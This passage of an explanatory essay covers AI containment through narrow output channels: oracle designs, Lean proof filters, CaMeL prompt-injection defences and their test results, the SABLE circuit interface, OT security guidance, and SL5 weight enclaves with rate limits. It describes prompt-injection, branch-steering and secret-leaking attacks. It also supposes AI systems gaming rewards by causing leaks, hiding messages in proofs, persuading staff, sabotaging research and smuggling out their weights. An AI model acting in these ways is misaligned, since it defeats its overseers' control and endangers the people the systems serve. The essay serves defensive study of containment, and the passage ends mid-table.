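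A delay between reading and acting gives staff time to check and slows the return path. Time alone may not improve their judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as inconsistent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion fades over months, but this does not show that it fades overnight. They also found that a slowed AI was less persuasive, but its messages were shorter too, so the weaker effect cannot be attributed to delay alone. Waiting can also be dangerous during a storm.

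Staff could instead give the report to an analyst who has no authority over the water plant. The analyst would read it and enter one of the 16 doses on a form. An operator who had not seen the report would check that dose against the meter and decide whether to use it. However persuasive the report was, it could affect the pump only through the analyst's choice of dose, which carries four bits of information.

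None of these experiments directly tested this arrangement either, and it depends on the analyst not phoning the operator to repeat the report's arguments. The restriction is easier to enforce with software, because engineers can give a program or model that reads the report no passwords, no internet access and no way to run commands. The drawback of the arrangement is that the operator has to judge a dose without knowing the reasons for it, and the form has no place for a useful warning about a cracked pipe.

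## How narrower outputs restore part of the guarantee

The analyst's form works because it reduces a page of text to one of 16 doses. Designers can also narrow the output before anyone reads it. They can make the AI system choose from a list, accept only answers a machine can check, confine untrusted text to labelled fields, or put a restricted interface between the system and the equipment. Each method restores some of the guarantees lost with free-form text, but rules out some questions people would like to ask.

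### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth Oracle, which picks its answer from a short list that people have written. Each question is a separate episode, which ends after people measure how good the answer was and the system receives its reward.

Suppose the water plant's network loses water overnight, and the engineers want to know which of 32 sections of pipe is leaking. The system receives the night's flow readings and returns a number from 1 to 32, which carries five bits. A crew digs up that section, and the reward is 1 if they find a leak and 0 if they don't. If the chance of a leak is 60 per cent in section 14 and 25 per cent in section 9, the expected reward is 0.6 for answering 14 and 0.25 for answering 9, so the system does best by naming the most likely section.

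The engineers can prepare for all 32 answers before they ask the system. If section 20 runs beside a gas main, they can take it off the list or tell the crew to dig there by hand. After that, the worst answer should waste only a day of digging. This protection comes from the list, so it holds even if training gave the system a goal other than the intended one.

The reward rule needs to be designed as carefully as the list, because it rewards the system for any leak the crew finds, even if the pipe wasn't leaking when the engineers asked. If section 9 is so brittle that digging would crack it seven times in ten, answering 9 earns at least 0.7 on average. The system would then get more reward by causing a leak than by finding one.

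A larger network might have 1,024 sections, so naming one would take ten bits. The engineers could ask two systems for five bits each, but if nobody can check the first answer before requesting the second, the systems could each supply half of a harmful ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore preferred questions that break into parts that people can verify one at a time. The first answer could name a district, and staff could shut that district's valves to see whether the loss stopped. They would wait for the result before asking which of the district's 32 sections to dig up.

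The main drawback is that people have to list every possible answer beforehand. If the real problem is a faulty flow meter and the list contains only pipes, the system cannot report the fault.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, can give any answer but gets a reward only for answers nobody reads. Suppose a random device hides one answer in 100, and the system can't predict which. A computer stores each hidden answer, later compares it with what happened, and rewards the system for accuracy. When people read an answer, the reward is zero whatever happens next.

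Let A(a) be the average reward for answer a when it is hidden. The system's expected reward is then

0.01 × A(a) + 0.99 × 0.

This sum does not include the answer's effect on its readers, so the system gains nothing by manipulating them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's market simulation, for example, a counterfactual Oracle would predict the company's undisturbed profit of 6, not the self-fulfilling 10.5, because a hidden prediction cannot change the profit.

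The system's forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them, which makes them useful as warnings. If the system predicts that the concentration in the tank will fall to 0.3 mg/L by Thursday, staff can raise the dose to prevent this without the system being penalised for a wrong forecast. However, they will miss one warning in 100. The method also requires an outcome that a computer can measure when nobody acts on the answer, so it does not work for a question like "How should we repair the pump?"

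This design changes the system's incentive but leaves the channel as wide as before. A 500-token answer can still carry about 8,300 bits, and nothing blocks a harmful answer if training gave the system some other goal. If several such systems are used and the device hides their answers at different times, one system's published answer could influence events so that another's hidden answer comes true. Hiding all their answers at the same time prevents this.

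### Answers that come with a proof

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a little work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A filter can accept only answers that pass such a check, and it does not matter who supplied them or why.

Proof checkers extend this to much of mathematics. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, people write a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of logic. According to *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), once someone has confirmed that the statement is the intended one, the correctness of the proof depends only on the kernel.

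In a containment design, the engineers could write the theorem and let the AI system supply the proof. The filter would run the kernel on the proof, discard the proof and report only whether it was valid. The filter would discard the proof because the system could hide a message in it. Most theorems have many proofs, and if a proof has 50 places where two steps could come in either order, the system can encode 50 bits in its choices.

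AI systems now produce mathematics of this kind in bulk. OpenAI's public repository contains hundreds of manuscripts, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean versions. It also describes a paper that assumes four extra derivatives of a function but cites a Lean result that assumes five. The Lean proof may be sound and still not cover the paper's claim, though this does not show that the paper's own argument is wrong.

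The kernel cannot detect such a mismatch, because it checks the proof and not what the statement means. Suppose the tank contains 0.9 mg/L and the water engineers want to know whether every setting on the list is safe for an hour at the highest expected demand of 1.5. Not every setting is safe, because a dose of 0.5 takes the tank to 0.425, below the limit of 0.5. But if the engineers write the amounts in tenths of a milligram using Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, Lean evaluates 5 − 15 as 0. In the formal version, the dirty water then removes no chlorine from the tank, which ends at 0.675, so the statement is true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

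*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists other ways a statement can go wrong. The statement may omit an assumption, or its conditions may be impossible to meet, which makes it trivially true. When a group of cooperating AI agents worked on 71 tasks in 2026, Lean accepted 34 of them because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. A hostile system could search for such flaws. The filter should therefore reject any submission that alters the engineers' definitions, and should list the axioms each proof uses, which Lean can do automatically.

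People still have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that finds those parts. It reduced the number of items to review by 94 to 99 per cent on average in three projects made up mostly of proofs, but by only 27.3 per cent in one made up mostly of definitions. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a Lean statement matches a paper's claim. The model can misjudge the match, but it cannot turn an unproved result into a proved one.

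The larger drawback for a contained system is that most advice can't be stated formally. Lean can check a claim about the tank's formula, but not whether the river will be muddy tomorrow.

### When only one answer is right

A checker that accepts all valid answers still lets the system choose among them. If 1,024 pumping schedules meet the engineers' requirements, the choice carries ten bits of information, and the system could pick the schedule that wears out a particular pump soonest.

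Under a stricter proposal, people can ask only questions with at most one valid answer. The person asking supplies a proof of this, and a gatekeeper program checks it before passing the question on. For example, someone could ask for the prime factors of 8,051 in increasing order, because the only correct answer is 83 and 97. If the system answers, the gatekeeper checks the answer and releases it exactly an hour after the question, so the timing carries no information. The system can therefore give only the correct answer or no answer.

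The AI can still choose to stay silent, which conveys up to one bit per question. If nobody knows whether an answer exists, staff cannot tell whether the AI failed to find one or is withholding it.

Few practical questions qualify. Engineers could make the cheapest pumping schedule unique by adding a rule for breaking ties, but the gatekeeper would then need a proof that no other schedule costs less, which could be far longer than the schedule. Questions with some ambiguity, where a general intelligence would be most useful, do not qualify at all. Requiring a unique answer also restricts only the official message, so a system could get around it if it could signal through its heat output or corrupt the gatekeeper's memory.

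### Keeping text out of the plan

Many tasks need more than a choice from a list but less than free text, such as an email address, a date or a dose. Each of these has a type, a fixed form that the value must take. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses typed fields to protect AI assistants from prompt injection in outsiders' emails and web pages. A contained model's report could be treated as untrusted text in the same way.

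Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows one request through the design. A user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A privileged model, which reads only the user's request, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
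2. An interpreter runs the program, fetches the email and marks its contents as untrusted.
3. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns a value that must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

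Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and its program has no step for forwarding files. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity, which here means that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan.

The text can still change the values the plan uses. Willison proposed the two-model split in 2023, and DeepMind's researchers later pointed out that a malicious email could get the quarantined model to return a stranger's address instead of Bob's. Both addresses have the right type, so only the policy can stop the reminder. Someone has to write and maintain such policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

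At the water plant, a fixed plan could take a dose from the report, check it against the rule for the tank and send it to the controller. However persuasive the report was, it could not add a step that closed valve 7, but it could still supply any dose the rule allowed.

### What later tests of CaMeL found

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel and two kinds of office work, with attacks hidden in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance.

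*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in that evaluation. In one, the user asked the assistant to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack. Neither is strong evidence against the design, although the payment case shows that the design cannot protect a user who asks the assistant to obey untrusted text.

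Later tests also show CaMeL blocking almost all attacks, but they suggest a larger loss of usefulness than earlier tests did. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared an adapted version of CaMeL with another defence. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran all 97 tasks without attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attacks because a recent model, even with no defence, resisted the original attacks selected for the study.

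| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks | 49 of 97 | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 18 of 48 with each of two models | 0 of 588 finished runs |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 32 and 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 finished runs |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, new attacks | 27.5% | 2.5%, against 17.5% with no defence |

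These tests used different models and settings, so the rows are not directly comparable. Two of the teams were also presenting rival designs. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues' system completed 36 of 48 tasks with one model and let through two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Still, turning on the policies cut the number of completed banking tasks by almost half with both models. Some of those tasks require the assistant to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which a strict policy forbids.

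Two of the five successful attacks came from a single task, in which the user told the assistant to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool it had, so the file's text could trigger almost any action without changing the plan.

Garby and colleagues also found two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. First, the interpreter marks a variable as secret if the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value can reveal the same secret. Second, a loop outside the interpreter retries failed plans. Each attempt reveals whether a policy blocked it, so repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

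The protection can also fail when one assistant passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three assistants, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applicants' records from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to simulate an attack. The coordinator included a summary of the records in its request to the messaging assistant, which treated the request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

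The proposed remedy sends instructions and data in separate fields, and the interpreter stops data from entering the instruction field. Across five models with 949 attacked tasks each, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each assistant, and never with the remedy. GPT-5.5, one of the newest models, resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these attacks may be too weak to test the best models properly. On a separate set of professional tasks, using CaMeL on each assistant lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the remedy lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered the rate by 13.4 points and the remedy by another 0.85.

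False values remain a problem even when the plan is secure. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes a program in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. The adapted assistants kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. But an attacker could place a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so that the program followed its branch for closing such notices and clicked through to a malicious site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) concludes that the data that selects a branch needs protection as well as the plan. At the water plant, a false report of a faulty sensor could cause the sensor to be switched off if the plan had a branch for doing so.

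CaMeL's policies also check one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before it runs, which could enforce a rule like "never stop the main pump while the backup is in pieces". In one experiment, this check caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, the researchers had designed those plans to need rules that CaMeL cannot easily express.

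### An outside model and a confidential circuit

*SABLE* (Li and Kim, 2026) restricts both what a model can send and what it can learn. It is designed for engineers who want help from a commercial language model but have promised a chip manufacturer to keep its technical data secret. The model proposes component sizes for a circuit, a simulator on the engineers' side tests them, and the model receives a scrubbed summary of the results before trying again. This loop resembles the one in the control placement, with a narrow interface in each direction.

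Each turn, the model must send a single structured message. The model may change only listed variables, and each value must be a plain number with an optional scale letter, such as 500u. If the message is malformed, the model gets one chance to correct it, and the run ends if the second attempt is also malformed. The engineers' software calculates whether the circuit passes, so the model can't pass just by claiming success. The model also can't change the supply voltage or the test signals, so it can't make the test easier that way.

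Li and Kim's threat model assumes that the company running the language model is curious but passive. The company may record and analyse everything it receives, and its model may send malicious values, but the company does not break into the engineers' computers. The protected information includes the manufacturer's device parameters, names of private designs, file locations and raw simulation data. The table summarises the attacks they considered.

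| Attack | Status |
|---|---|
| Asking directly for protected data | Blocked and tested |
| Hiding a command inside a value | Blocked and tested |
| Carrying protected text from earlier reasoning into a later prompt | Blocked and tested |
| Keeping the model's reasoning on the company's own servers | Outside the design's scope |
| Learning from timing or types of error | Partly addressed |

Most of the protection comes from lists of what is allowed. The model can use only 28 approved functions and receive at most 20 kinds of reading about each device, and anything not on a list is blocked. A scrubber also searches the remaining text for private names and file paths. Li and Kim treat it as a secondary defence, since it can miss a name that matches none of its patterns.

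The audit tried eight fixed attacks, two readings of real circuits through the live system, and ten sessions in which another language model had eight turns to adapt its attack. None produced a leak. This is encouraging, but ten sessions are too few to rule out a true leak rate of about one session in four. The leak detector also relied on planted markers and the scrubber's own patterns, so it could miss a real secret for the same reason the scrubber did.

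The audit checked each response individually and did not test what someone could work out from many of them. The company might estimate the manufacturer's parameters by combining permitted readings from different operating conditions. Li and Kim exclude such leaks from their claims and say they have not proved noninterference. Where these leaks matter, they suggest running a model on the engineers' own premises.

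The restricted interface still left enough information for useful work. Li and Kim gave 11 models one run on each of two circuits, with up to 15 attempts per run. Seven models produced a working oscillator, and four produced a working amplifier. One of the failed amplifiers met the targets for gain and bandwidth but would have been unstable, and only a separate stability check caught the problem.

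Too little information can also hide a failure. When Li and Kim turned off one group of measurements, the run finished sooner and reported a pass, because the software had silently stopped checking part of the specification. They now record both the result and which requirements the software checked.

SABLE offers less protection against a contained AI system than against a passive company, because the AI might attack the interface. A bad proposal also does much less harm in a simulator than at a water plant.

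### Separating the setting from the report

Replacing the 500-token report with one of 16 settings restores the four-bit limit and the protection the rule gives the tank. But the engineers lose the model's explanation, its level of uncertainty, and any warning about a drifting sensor or a cracked pipe.

A few extra codes would recover some of this. Each hour, the model could send one of 16 settings, one of eight reasons, and a yes or no to "inspect the pipes". That gives 256 possible messages, or eight bits an hour. The controller would receive only the setting, and the rest would go to a screen for staff. A false request for an inspection would waste staff time, but a false "no" could do more harm if staff relied on it, so they should keep to their usual inspections whatever the code. The codes still can't describe a problem that nobody anticipated.

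If a person reads the full report while the controller receives only the setting, the guarantees cover less. The tank stays protected if the controller applies its rule to doses that staff enter by hand as well as to those from the model. But the limit of four bits an hour no longer describes the model's influence over the plant, because someone persuaded by the report might close a valve, relax the filter's rule or switch off the controller.

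The reader should therefore be the analyst, who has no authority over the plant. The report should also travel over a separate link, so that a bug in the software that displays text can't affect the settings. If the report mentions a cracked pipe, the analyst could request an inspection on a second form that names only the section of pipe. The crew would then inspect it and judge for themselves. This could take a day, so the plant would still need its own leak detectors for a pipe that bursts within the hour.

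## Complete designs for industrial plants and AI data centres

Most published designs for industrial plants send readings out to an AI system and leave people to decide what to do with its advice, so they combine the monitoring and advisory placements. Designs for AI data centres put the barrier around the model instead, mainly to stop spies from stealing it or tampering with it. Engineers have put a simple plant design into service, but no one has built the strictest data-centre designs.

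### Pushing data out of the plant

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) sets out a general approach for plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with seven partner agencies, representing seven countries in all.

Data at the water plant would take roughly this path. A server inside the OT network selects or summarises the readings the model needs and pushes them out, so the model never logs in to fetch them. The readings pass through a staging buffer, where auditors can inspect the transfers, on their way to the business network. The model runs there and recommends a dose. An engineer reviews the recommendation under the plant's usual procedure for approving changes, then enters any new dose from inside the plant.

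The agencies recommend "one-way transfer patterns and audited staging buffers" where data has to reach a business network. They do not require a data diode, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections might meet the recommendation, although it gives a weaker guarantee. The staging buffer keeps a record and avoids a direct connection between the two networks. Unlike a release buffer, it does not need to hide timing signals, because the sender is the trusted plant.

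The stated aim is to prevent the AI system from becoming a lasting route for attackers into the plant. The design was meant to guard against intruders and honest mistakes, not a model pursuing its own plans. But if hardware enforces the one-way flow, the outward link protects the controllers equally well against all three.

CISA and its partners are more cautious about the control placement but do not rule it out. They advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can spread before operators notice them. Where an AI system changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, independent sensors and points at which a person must step in. They also say the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation if the AI system performs badly.

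The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible but false information. The Simplex rule for the hourly chlorine setting fits well with this, since it leaves the safety decision to a fixed calculation. But if the controller accepted the settings automatically, the AI would still be actively controlling it without a person involved, which the agencies want plants to limit. An engineer could approve each setting, though someone who approves 24 a day may soon start approving them without thought.

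The agencies expect that plants can move their software safety thresholds from set values to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns, as they gain experience. This part of the guidance fits less well with a fixed filter, because engineers usually can't test an anomaly detector on every possible input, as they could the rule for the tank. But the detector may notice a sticking chlorine sensor that a simple limit would miss, so a plant could use it to raise alarms while the fixed rule still controls the pump.

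Manufacturers may also put AI on the wrong side of the link. The agencies report that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. If a new chlorine pump has such a model, a diode between the plant and the business network does not contain it. The agencies therefore tell buyers to ask where each model runs, whether the device can work without the vendor's cloud, and whether the operator can switch the AI features off.

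The guidance is voluntary. BP and several security vendors, including Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it. Their involvement gives it some practical grounding, but the vendors also have an interest in plants buying more protection.

### An assistant at two gas power plants

GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their control computers, has deployed a language-model assistant at two gas power plants. Fu and Gabriel (2026), who work for the company, describe it in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*. The assistant helps engineers find out why a turbine has tripped, meaning its controller has shut it down to protect it.

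One turbine controller in the study runs 28,189 small blocks of logic, connected by almost 30,000 signals. A block might switch on a warning when one input is true and another is false. To explain an automatic shutdown, an engineer traces the shutdown signal back through the blocks that could have caused it, which can take hours.

Engineers first export a file from the tool used to program the controllers. Software on a single server at the plant turns the file into a graph of which signals feed which blocks. The assistant can also read the plant's alarms and its historian, a database of past measurements. It shows its findings to engineers and operators but has no permission to write to the control system. The design uses the monitoring placement followed by the advisory one, both inside the plant.

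"Air-gapped" here means that the plant's data does not go out to the internet, which rules out a cloud-hosted model. The assistant is still connected to the plant, through a link that Fu and Gabriel describe as read-only, and they do not mention a diode. Reading a database normally involves sending it requests, so the assistant's server can probably affect the database, at least by keeping it busy. A setting that forbids writing is also easier to undo than a diode's missing return fibre. The read-only link seems reasonable for a small local model that nobody suspects of hostility, but it would not support the noninterference proof.

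#### Two abandoned prototypes

The first prototype used a model that can interpret images to build the graph from a 6,979-page PDF of the control logic. Results from individual pages looked plausible, but problems appeared across the full document. About 65 per cent of the pages were not diagrams, and the model reported nonexistent parts on them. It also missed connections that ran from one page to the next, and some labels in the PDF did not match the names inside the controller.

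Only 51 per cent of the connections it reported were real, even under a lenient comparison. It copied 36 per cent of the equations exactly, down from 75 per cent on a sample of 100 pages. The run took 3.1 hours on four high-end AI chips and cost about $124. Fu and Gabriel could not measure how many real connections it missed, so it may have performed worse overall than these figures suggest.

The team then asked the controls engineers and learned that the programming tool could export the same logic directly as a table. Ordinary software turned the table's 168,220 rows into a graph in under ten seconds. The image model had taken three hours to approximate this information, which the plant already had in exact form.

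The second prototype used the correct graph but let a language model decide how to search it. The model could call several search tools any number of times. The replacement offers eight kinds of search written in advance. Fu and Gabriel compared the two using the same language model and graph, asking each of 40 questions three times.

| Measure | Model plans the search | Fixed searches |
|---|---|---|
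| Average score for correct answers | 85% | 94% |
| Median time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Average tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Overlap between the parts found in repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

In the last row, a score of 1.0 means that repeated runs found exactly the same blocks and signals. The planning model made up to 31 searches per question and occasionally made none.

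The accuracy gap is the least certain of these results. Software generated the questions from templates built around a single alarm, and another language model marked the answers. The differences in cost and consistency don't depend on that marking, and they also follow from the design, since a fixed search always returns the same result for the same input from the same graph.

#### What the model still does

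In the version now in use, simple rules first try to recognise the question. If they fail, the language model chooses one of the eight searches or marks the question as unsupported. This is enumerated output with nine options, so the choice carries at most about 3.2 bits. Fixed software then finds the named signal and asks the engineer to choose if several blocks share the name. It runs the search within set limits, such as 150 blocks and signals per result, and records whether a limit cut the result short.

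The language model also explains the result in words. This free-form explanation may contain mistakes, but the model cannot change the graph beside it, so an engineer can easily check a doubtful claim against the graph.

When Fu and Gabriel replayed a turbine trip from October 2025, the graph supplied the possible causes and the measurements identified the one that had occurred. The turbine had tripped because a valve's measured position did not match its commanded position. The assistant traced the shutdown signal back through the graph to the block that compares the two positions. The historian then showed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved.

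This replay is the only field case that Fu and Gabriel report. The plants' rules stop the company from collecting usage data, so Fu and Gabriel can't say whether the assistant shortens investigations or prevents outages. The case shows that a plant can run such a system on one local server without giving it control of anything. It provides no evidence of how well the design would work if the model tried to mislead the engineer, for example by giving a true but incomplete explanation.

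### Weight Enclaves

In an AI data centre, by contrast, the most valuable secret is often the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. An inward-only link would keep the weights in, but it would also prevent anyone from reading the model's answers. Designers therefore need an outward channel that can carry answers but can't be used to steal the weights.

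A 2024 report from RAND, a US research institute, introduced five security levels for this problem. According to the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 can probably stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

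*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for the highest security level, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. The requirements assume an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion, the help of a state and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. The main example of a defender is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept a much narrower output channel.

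Data from outside first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Data that passes these checks moves to an internal network with no outside connections. Within that network, the most sensitive models run in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building. Staff can send requests and code into an enclave, but the code must first pass tests and carry a digital signature. Outputs leave the enclave through hardware that limits how many bits can cross per second.

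The connection carries data both ways, but the rate limit applies in only one direction. For the people who read the outputs, this is the advisory placement with an open return path through their next request. Programs also read some of the outputs, since Thiergart and colleagues expect models to write research experiments and run them on confined machines in the wider network, outside the enclaves. Where that code helps to train the next model, the arrangement begins to resemble the control placement, with the company's training software in the role of the chlorine pump.

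Running the experiments outside is still a sensible precaution, because it keeps the weights away from code that nobody has fully reviewed. As with the Linux extensions, passing a test would not show that the code was harmless.

The weakest stage may be the screening of incoming data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are not good enough against skilled attackers, and they list this as an open problem. A model that reads a cleverly poisoned document could start working for the document's author inside the enclave, and the rate limit would be one of the few remaining barriers to what it could send out.

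### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) covers a narrower task, inference, which means running models that somebody else has already trained. Its data centre is also meant to reach SL5, with strictly separated partitions, data diodes and formally verified protocols for passing data between the partitions.

Any such centre has to let questions in and answers out. If each route uses a diode, the inward diode stops weights from leaving along the question route, and the outward diode stops an intruder from entering along the answer route. The outward diode does not stop weights from leaving disguised as answers, so the answer route also needs a filter or a rate limit. If people read the answers, this is the advisory placement, and their later questions form a return path into the centre.

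Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March. They started from the losses that a data centre must avoid, listed the steps needed to run a model, and cut every step and feature they could do without. Their design is a custom-built centre with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight restrictions on what anyone may bring in. It runs only intermittently, and its users must tolerate delays.

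A release buffer would work well with answers sent in batches at set times. The delays make the centre unsuitable for a chatbot or an agent that needs a quick reply at every step. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access will keep most users away, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In emergency response, the delays would probably be acceptable for planning shelter supplies but not for directing an ambulance.

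Fixed software gives attackers fewer chances to insert something, but it also makes it harder for staff to correct a fault or replace a model that has started to behave badly. A containment plan would need a quick way to stop the whole centre, such as a power switch that does not depend on the computers inside.

### A terabyte at 1,000 bits a second

The rate limit is the part of these designs whose effect is easiest to calculate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. If a thief can use the whole of a link limited to 1,000 bits a second, the theft takes

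8 × 10^12 / 1,000 = 8 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 250 years. The thief could control every computer in the enclave and the answer would be the same, provided that separate hardware enforces the limit. Thiergart and colleagues value it for this reason: it still works when nobody detects the attack.

A commercial service needs far more than 1,000 bits a second. According to *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a forum post, OpenAI's older o1-mini model generated 220 tokens a second. At up to 16.6 bits a token, as in the 500-token report, even one user could need about 3,700 bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' estimates for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs imply about 400 million tokens a second at full capacity, or up to 6.6 billion bits.

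| Output allowed | Limit in bits per second | Time to send one terabyte | Time to send 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 500-token report every 8 seconds | 1,000 | 250 years | 25 years |
| One fast stream of text | 3,700 | 69 years | 7 years |
| 10,000 fast streams | 37 million | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| A 200,000-GPU cluster at full capacity | 6.6 billion | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |

A limit high enough for a large public service therefore gives almost no protection by itself. These theft times assume that every outgoing bit carries stolen weights, but then customers would receive nonsense and complain. A careful thief would hide the weights in normal-looking answers, which is much slower. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to check a model's outputs for hidden weights, with the goal of stretching covert theft from minutes and hours to days and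 years. At the earlier estimate of 0.1 hidden bits per token, a theft from the cluster would take a little over two days, and a service with a hundredth of the traffic would have most of a year to catch the thief.

An internal research lab can manage with a much lower limit. At 1,000 bits a second, an enclave can send more than 10,000 reports a day of 500 tokens each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, combining many results into one, or sending out a short plan that less capable models outside the enclave can carry out.

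The limit also makes it harder to move weights legitimately. The SL5 draft does not allow a direct network connection between enclaves, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. One idea in the draft is for couriers to carry each day's updates between them. Those drives would be a far faster way to steal the weights than the link, so their safety would depend on encryption and on the rule that at least two people must authorise sensitive operations.

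#### What the 250 years assumes

The calculation depends on the size of the model. The forum poster had liked upload limits but became less confident in them as companies released smaller models, and guessed, with very low confidence, that o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At eight bits each, these would occupy 100 gigabytes and take 25 years to send through the same link, which may still be longer than the secret is worth keeping. A model of ten billion parameters would take two and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues state that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it.

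Having more links also speeds up theft. If ten enclaves hold copies of a one-terabyte model, and each has its own link at 1,000 bits a second, a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each. The theft then takes 25 years instead of 250.

Leaks outside the official link can matter more than the limit on that link. A leak of five kilobits per second, roughly what MIRI was willing to tolerate, would carry out a terabyte in about 51 years, regardless of the link's limit.

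A rival company may not need to steal a model's weights, because it can train its own model to imitate the better model's answers. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets to protect. A limit on bits slows imitation, but every useful answer that leaves the enclave can still be used as a training example.

### What protection from theft does for containment

A model that copies itself to an outside computer has to move the same weights as a human thief, so a rate limit delays both equally. The air gap prevents the model from renting computers, writing to strangers or breaking into another company, unless a person or program outside does it on the model's behalf. Both measures help contain the model without anyone having to understand its intentions.

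These designs do much less to control the content of answers. A link so slow that leaking the weights would take 250 years can still carry a harmful 500-token report in about eight seconds. An engineer persuaded by that report could close the hospital's valve even if the weights never leaked.

Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, meaning models whose goals conflict with those of their developers, as a kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or smuggle out their own weights. They believe that defences against spies cover much of the problem, but acknowledge that the first draft contains no measures designed specifically for such models. They may add some in later versions.

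The overlap is probably large for smuggling but small for sabotage. A spy who wants to ruin a research programme has to get in first, and most of the measures in the draft make that harder. A misaligned model is already inside, has permission to run, and produces the outputs staff are waiting for. Staff could read its experiments and repeat some on separate equipment, but this takes time from the research the model was supposed to speed up.

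Some protections against spies could make containment harder. The SL5 draft calls for data to be encrypted when it enters and leaves the AI chips, so that a compromised host computer cannot read it. An output filter running on that computer could not read it either. Engineers would have to place the filter where the text is readable, such as on a separate machine that holds the key, and that machine would need the same protection as the chips.

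A one-way link that prevents outsiders from tampering with the model preserves its bad tendencies as well as its good ones. If training has produced a model that gives subtly harmful advice, even a well-built data centre will reliably deliver that advice.

### Deployed, specified and proposed

The table sorts the main designs by what exists so far. None of those for data centres has a reported installation.

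| Design | Placement | What restricts the link | Status |
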